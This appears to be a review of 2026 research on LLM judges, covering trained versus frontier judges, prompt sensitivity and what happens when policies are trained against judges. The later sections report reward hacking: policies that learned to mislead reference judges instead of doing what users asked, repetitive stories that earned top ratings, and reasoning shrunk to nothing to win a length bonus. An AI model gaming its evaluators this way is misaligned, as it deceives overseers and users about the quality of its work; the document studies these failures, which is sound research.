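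Fine-tuning sometimes helps judges on unfamiliar tasks. *RoboJudge* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to judge generated videos of robots and tested it on two outside benchmarks. On VideoPhy2, the correlation between its scores and the reference scores for physical plausibility rose from 0.179 to 0.299 after fine-tuning, then to 0.346 after reinforcement learning. Performance on Physion-Eval was measured with Youden's $J$, which is 0 for a judge that can't tell good videos from bad and 1 for a perfect one. Fine-tuning raised it from 0.056 to 0.105, but reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.093. All three versions were close to useless on Physion-Eval, so the 0.012 drop is little evidence about either method.

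### Frontier models in late 2026

The 2025 papers mostly compared their judges with GPT-4o, o1-mini and the first DeepSeek-R1, and some later papers still use these baselines. *J4R* (2026), for example, reports that its 7B judge beats GPT-4o by 6.7% on reasoning benchmarks. General models have improved a great deal since those baseline models were released.

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent comparison. It covers 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, such as recalling a statute or drafting an indictment. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders, and its score is the average of the two. The lead author also led the work on Think-J, and so has experience training reasoning judges.

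| Model | Judge training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 78.3 |
| Branch-and-Rethink 8B | Reinforcement learning | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | None | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | None | 74.9 |
| GPT-4o | None | 74.6 |
| RRM 7B | Reinforcement learning | 69.2 |
| RM-R1 7B, from an instruction-tuned model | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 68.2 |
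| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 65.8 |

Trained judges still beat the models they started from, but only slightly. RM-R1 scores 2.4 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B, which is near the margin of error for a test of this size. Trained judges have also lost their lead over reasoning models of the same size. Qwen3-8B, a general model from 2025, beats RRM and RM-R1 by more than 6 points with no training as a judge, and even the 4B version beats them, so switching to a newer small model would have helped more than training the older one. Training can still help a newer model, since the Branch-and-Rethink judge, from the Qwen3 family, beats Qwen3-8B and matches DeepSeek-R1.

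The frontier models score much higher. Claude Opus 4.7 beats the Branch-and-Rethink judge by 8.6 points. Long reasoning explains very little of the gap, because Claude scored 86.2 with its thinking turned off. Its advantage probably comes from broader knowledge and ability, including in Chinese law, that a small model can't acquire from preference pairs.

Training on legal data narrowed the gap somewhat. Huang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on legal pairs that GPT-5.2 had labelled, with a reward for the right verdict:

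| Judge | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| GRPO on 6,000 pairs | 76.2 | 63.8 |
| GRPO on 39,000 pairs | 79.0 | 70.8 |
| Prompted, with a reference answer | 82.3 | 71.1 |

They call the gains limited and inconsistent. That seems a little harsh on the larger runs, which added 3.3 and 5.0 points. But showing the untrained model a reference answer helped more. Developers don't always have a reference answer, though, and a judge that needs one is less useful for open-ended requests.

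The labels make the top scores hard to interpret. For tasks without a checkable answer, a proprietary model scored the answers against a rubric, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which a human annotator agreed with the resulting preference. This filtering may favor judges that resemble the scoring model. When annotators rechecked 5% of the pairs without seeing the earlier labels, they agreed with each other about 80% of the time. Claude's 86.9 is above that level, so beyond this point a higher score may mean only that a model shares the labels' quirks. This uncertainty is too small to explain why the older trained judges score below 70.

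Trained judges may also have trouble with answers from models newer than those in their training data. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that the usual tests don't check for this. *LegalRewardBench* includes answers from about 30 models, many of them recent, so RRM and RM-R1 face unfamiliar writing as well as an unfamiliar subject. Their low scores don't show which causes more trouble.

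### The prompt can matter more than the training

Changing the prompt can also shift a prompted model's score by more than the usual difference between a trained judge and the model it is compared with. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested several recent models with different prompts on about 250 judgments. DeepSeek V4 Pro was right 99.6% of the time with the basic prompt and 82.3% with a long one. About 16% of its verdicts changed from true to false, so the long prompt mainly made it too strict. Gemini 3.7 Flash instead improved from 94.8% to 98.0%, and GPT-5.5 lost only 2 points.

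A trained judge usually gets the prompt it was trained with, while a general model often gets a prompt shared by every model in the test. If the shared prompt suits the general model poorly, the trained judge will seem to generalize better than it does. Trying several prompts on a separate set of pairs and using the best one for each general model would make the comparison fairer.

When the task is clear and the reference answer is good, it may hardly matter which frontier model is the judge. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judge the same 1,540 puzzle solutions. Each pair of judges agreed on 95% to 97% of them, and none favored answers from its own model family by as much as a point. The paper concludes that judge quality has reached a plateau. The judges could share mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove they are accurate, but it leaves little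 room for a specially trained judge to improve on them in such tasks, except by costing less.

Agreement was lowest, at 90.9%, between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on answers from the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which were longer and gave the judges more to disagree about. More training or a larger model may not settle every such disagreement, because some verdicts depend on facts that the judge doesn't know and can't find in the answer, such as whether a program runs. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that run code, search for sources or consult other models before deciding. It reports uneven gains on existing preference benchmarks, which seldom require outside evidence, and calls for tests that do.

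## What happens when another model is trained against a reasoning judge?

A benchmark tests a judge on a fixed set of answers, but a policy in training keeps changing its answers in response to the judge. Suppose a judge overrates one kind of bad answer that makes up only one in 1,000 answers. This fault hardly affects the judge's benchmark accuracy. But whenever the policy writes such an answer, it earns an unusually high reward, and training makes similar answers more likely. If each training step raised the odds of such an answer by 1%, their share would reach 2% after 300 steps, 28% after 600 and 89% after 900. The numbers are invented, but a rare fault can similarly stay hidden for most of a run and then affect most of the policy's answers.

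Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy's reward rises while the real quality of its answers falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a central concern because the policy learns from its own changing answers, not from a fixed set of examples. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the gap between a judge's reward and true quality grows the harder you train against the judge. To see the gap, you need a second standard that isn't used to train the policy. In most experiments this is a stronger judge, which can have its own faults.

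### Judges that learned from gpt-oss-120b

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, researchers at Meta and Yale used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the reference judge. It scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale of 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores.

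The judges without reasoning learned by supervised fine-tuning to output only the score. The reasoning judges, of up to 8 billion parameters, first imitated gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then trained with GRPO, where a readable score $\hat s$ earned

$$1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81}$$

if the reference score was $s$, and an unreadable one earned −1. This second stage mainly improved the format. After imitation alone, 5% to 10% of outputs were malformed, for example because they repeated themselves or never stopped, and GRPO reduced that to less than 1%.

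The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new requests.

### Which policies improved

Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent the fall. A penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't prevent it either, at any of the four weights tested.

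For policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Scores declined for policies trained against the 1.7B reasoning judge, though less severely than for those trained against the 1.7B judge without reasoning.

Agreement between the small judges and gpt-oss-120b did not predict these results. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance:

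| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies, by gpt-oss-120b's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | Strong improvement |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | Strong improvement |

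If you had picked the judge that agreed with gpt-oss-120b most often on fixed answers, you would have chosen the 14B judge with rubrics. But training against the 4B judge that had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning produced far better policies by the reference standard.

### Why the reference judge's reasoning mattered

The judges trained by GRPO alone also reasoned before scoring, so reasoning by itself didn't produce the strong policies. Those judges hadn't been trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. At 4B, the imitation stage raised agreement by less than a point, but only the judge that went through it produced strong policies. Policies also improved very little when the judge was Qwen3-4B with no further training, prompted to reason.

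Judges that reasoned at greater length also gave a more useful reward by the reference standard. The researchers trained versions of the 8B judge on shorter reasoning from gpt-oss-120b. The judges' own reasoning then averaged 43, 200 or 982 tokens, and their agreement was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. Policies trained against the 43-token judge earned high rewards soonest but showed the worst reward hacking. Those trained against the 200-token judge did better, especially with Qwen2.5-7B, but on average did worse than those trained against the 982-token judge. The extra length came from the examples the judges imitated, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning that grows longer during reinforcement learning would help.

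But the strong scores came at least partly from answers that mislead judges. The researchers read 100 answers from the Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found that it consistently relied on misleading the judge instead of doing what the user asked. They had already warned gpt-oss-120b about such answers in the scoring prompt, and several stronger warnings didn't help.

The answers also misled a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing half of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark in which a model compares each answer with a baseline's, GPT-4.1 gave this 8B policy a score of 89.6%. Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, scored 85.2%. The Llama policy trained against another 8B reasoning judge, which compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again by misleading the judge.

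A judge trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning probably picks up its blind spots along with its standards. When a policy exploits one of them, both that judge and gpt-oss-120b raise its score. A judge without that training has blind spots that gpt-oss-120b may not share, so when a policy exploits one of those, gpt-oss-120b's reference score falls and exposes the problem. So despite the main result, the reasoning judges may have been no harder to fool. Human ratings of the policies' answers could settle this, but the researchers didn't collect any.

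### When the reference judge doesn't reason

Raychev and colleagues got the opposite ranking in creative writing. Their reference judge, a fine-tuned 32B Qwen3 model, gives only a verdict. It learned from votes on Reddit stories and agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. Smaller Qwen3 judges then learned from its verdicts, either by supervised fine-tuning without reasoning or by GRPO with reasoning. The researchers had a policy write two stories for each prompt and used DPO to train it to prefer the one the judge chose.

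The reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often at every size, but the judges without reasoning produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average lead at each policy's best point was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67% on the usual scale. The 95% interval lay above zero for five of the eight gaps. Policies trained against reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by 130 points on average compared with 60.

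A 4B policy trained against the GRPO-trained 4B judge peaked at 803 Elo but had fallen to 501 by step 460. A policy trained against the same judge before GRPO had a lower peak but was at 542 by that step. GRPO made the judge much more accurate on fixed pairs, but the policy trained against it ended slightly worse.

More judge training didn't always help either. In a separate test, a judge saved after 250 steps of GRPO trained a better policy than the version saved after 300 steps, even though it was less accurate (79.2% versus 82.3%). A developer who keeps the most accurate checkpoint could therefore end up with a worse reward.

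These results fit the Meta and Yale study better than they first seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO alone, and reasoning judges trained that way also failed in the Meta and Yale study. In both studies, the winning judges also worked the way the reference judge did, reasoning in the Meta and Yale study and answering directly in Raychev and colleagues' study. Raychev and colleagues say this similarity may explain part of their result. When they had a larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the policy trained without a reasoning judge only 42 times, which is close to chance.

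A policy could earn a high rating even if its writing was repetitive. One of the policies trained against a judge without reasoning began 94% of its stories with the same line when its rating peaked.

### Do better critiques make better rewards?

A judge that gives sound reasons might be harder to exploit than one that only reaches the right verdicts. Zongqi Wang and colleagues tested this with RM-NLHF, whose judge earns a bonus when its reasons match human ones. They trained one 7B policy against this judge and another against a judge rewarded only for its verdicts, then had four recent models compare the two policies on Arena-Hard v2. The RM-NLHF policy won 52.33% of comparisons on average and lost 39.41%, with the rest tied. Its lead was largest, at 23.3 points, when Gemini 3 Pro compared the answers, and smallest, at 5.5 points, when Qwen3-Max-Thinking did. Its answers were also shorter,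 so a preference for longer answers can't explain its lead.

The same two judges also picked the best of several programs from an untrained policy. This is a mild form of training against the judge, because every extra candidate is another chance for a bad program that the judge overrates. The figures show how often the chosen program passed its tests on HumanEval+, a set of coding problems:

| Judge | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 8 |
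|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for verdicts only | 76.3 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
| RM-NLHF | 77.0 | 81.0 | 86.0 |

With more programs to choose from, the RM-NLHF judge chose better and the other judge chose slightly worse. No model graded these programs, so this is stronger evidence than the wins on Arena-Hard.

Binghai Wang and colleagues used their judge, whose reward multiplies verdict correctness by the match with human reasons, to train a 30B policy. These are its scores on Arena-Hard v2:

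| Policy | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training against a judge | 41.12 | 12.61 |
| Trained against a judge rewarded for verdicts only | 62.00 | 19.10 |
| Trained against a judge also rewarded for reasons | 69.08 | 21.22 |

The 7-point lead in creative writing is well outside the confidence intervals, but the intervals for hard prompts overlap. The judge rewarded for verdicts alone produced about three-quarters of the total gain on both halves. The researchers suggest that better reasons matter more in creative writing because its prompts include constraints, such as word limits and required elements, that a careless judge overlooks.

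Li and colleagues compared both methods with their own, EnGRICH, by training the same 4B policy against each judge for 100 steps:

| Judge's training reward | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy training | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Verdict only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Qwen team's method | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

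The two earlier methods barely differ from the verdict reward here, just as they barely improved the judges themselves in Li and colleagues' tests. IFEval is the most informative column because a program checks whether each answer follows its instructions, such as a minimum length. Only the EnGRICH policy's IFEval score improved. The other three policies' scores fell slightly while their Arena-Hard scores rose by about 4 points. This could be an early sign of reward hacking, though the drops amount to only a handful of prompts.

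Lai and colleagues also report that rewarding a judge for sound reasons made the policies trained against it better and more stable. Together, the experiments suggest that better critiques can make a better reward, but the benefit varies a lot. The runs by Zongqi Wang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues were short. In the Meta and Yale study, scores rose sharply only after 700 steps or more, so a run of 100 steps may end before a policy finds the judge's worst faults.

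### What an Indic policy gained and lost

Raj and colleagues trained one policy against their 26B judge for English and Indian languages. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge compared neighboring answers around a ring, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. They then tested the trained policy on many benchmarks.

The policy improved by 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and by 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, which covers academic knowledge. It also gained 5.8 points on graduate-level science and 4.4 on following instructions in Indian languages. It left fewer answers empty or incomplete, which may explain some of these gains.

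The policy lost 24 to 38 points of F1 on four tests that ask for a short phrase copied from a passage. The right phrase appeared about as often as before, but the policy now wrapped it in a sentence. If the expected answer is two words and the policy adds twelve more, recall is perfect but precision is only 2/14, so F1 falls from 100 to 25. The judge may have been right to prefer friendly full sentences in conversation, where they are often better, but the policy also used them on tasks where they lower the score.

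Translation suffered more serious damage. Before this training, the policy used the English script 98.6% of the time when asked to translate into English. Afterward it did so only 24.5% of the time, and it often just copied the source text. Training against a judge can therefore improve a policy overall and still seriously damage a skill that the judge's comparisons don't cover.

Raj and colleagues first tried to prevent such losses by using programs to grade the answers to 30% of the prompts, which were mathematics and multiple-choice questions. But GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all earn the same reward, and a policy that solves a problem 99% of the time gets all 16 answers in a group right 85% of the time. Filtering out such groups removed 35% to 49% of the program-graded groups and none of the judged ones. This reduced the share of program-graded prompts to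 closer to 20%, and the researchers abandoned the run.

They had more success by training the policy to imitate its own earlier version, token by token, on answers it wrote itself. This recovered 81% of the losses on the six damaged benchmarks and kept about three-quarters of the gains in code and mathematics. The training prompts contained no translation or phrase-copying tasks. The method lowered the policy's scores by 2.6 points on IFEval and 4.8 on grade-school mathematics in Indian languages.

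### Reasoning that the judge never sees

The policy in this experiment also reasons before it answers. The length of that reasoning is separate from the length of the judge's critiques, some of which were cut off by a token cap. The judge received only the policy's final answers, so its verdicts did not directly reward or penalize the length of the policy's reasoning, and Raj and colleagues found that this length drifted.

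One attempt to control the length of the policy's reasoning gave a bonus to the answer with the shortest reasoning in each group. The average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the policy's score from the judge rose. Some answer in the group is always the shortest, so the bonus keeps favoring shorter reasoning however short it already is. The judge's score didn't reveal the problem because an answer can look just as good without any reasoning behind it.

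A second design rewarded reasoning for being close to a target length. It still shortened the reasoning by 60% and lowered the policy's score on AIME, whose problems take many steps to solve, by more than 25 points. The researchers finally settled on a penalty that applies only above a generous limit. As with MR. Judge's cutoff, length below the limit doesn't affect the reward.
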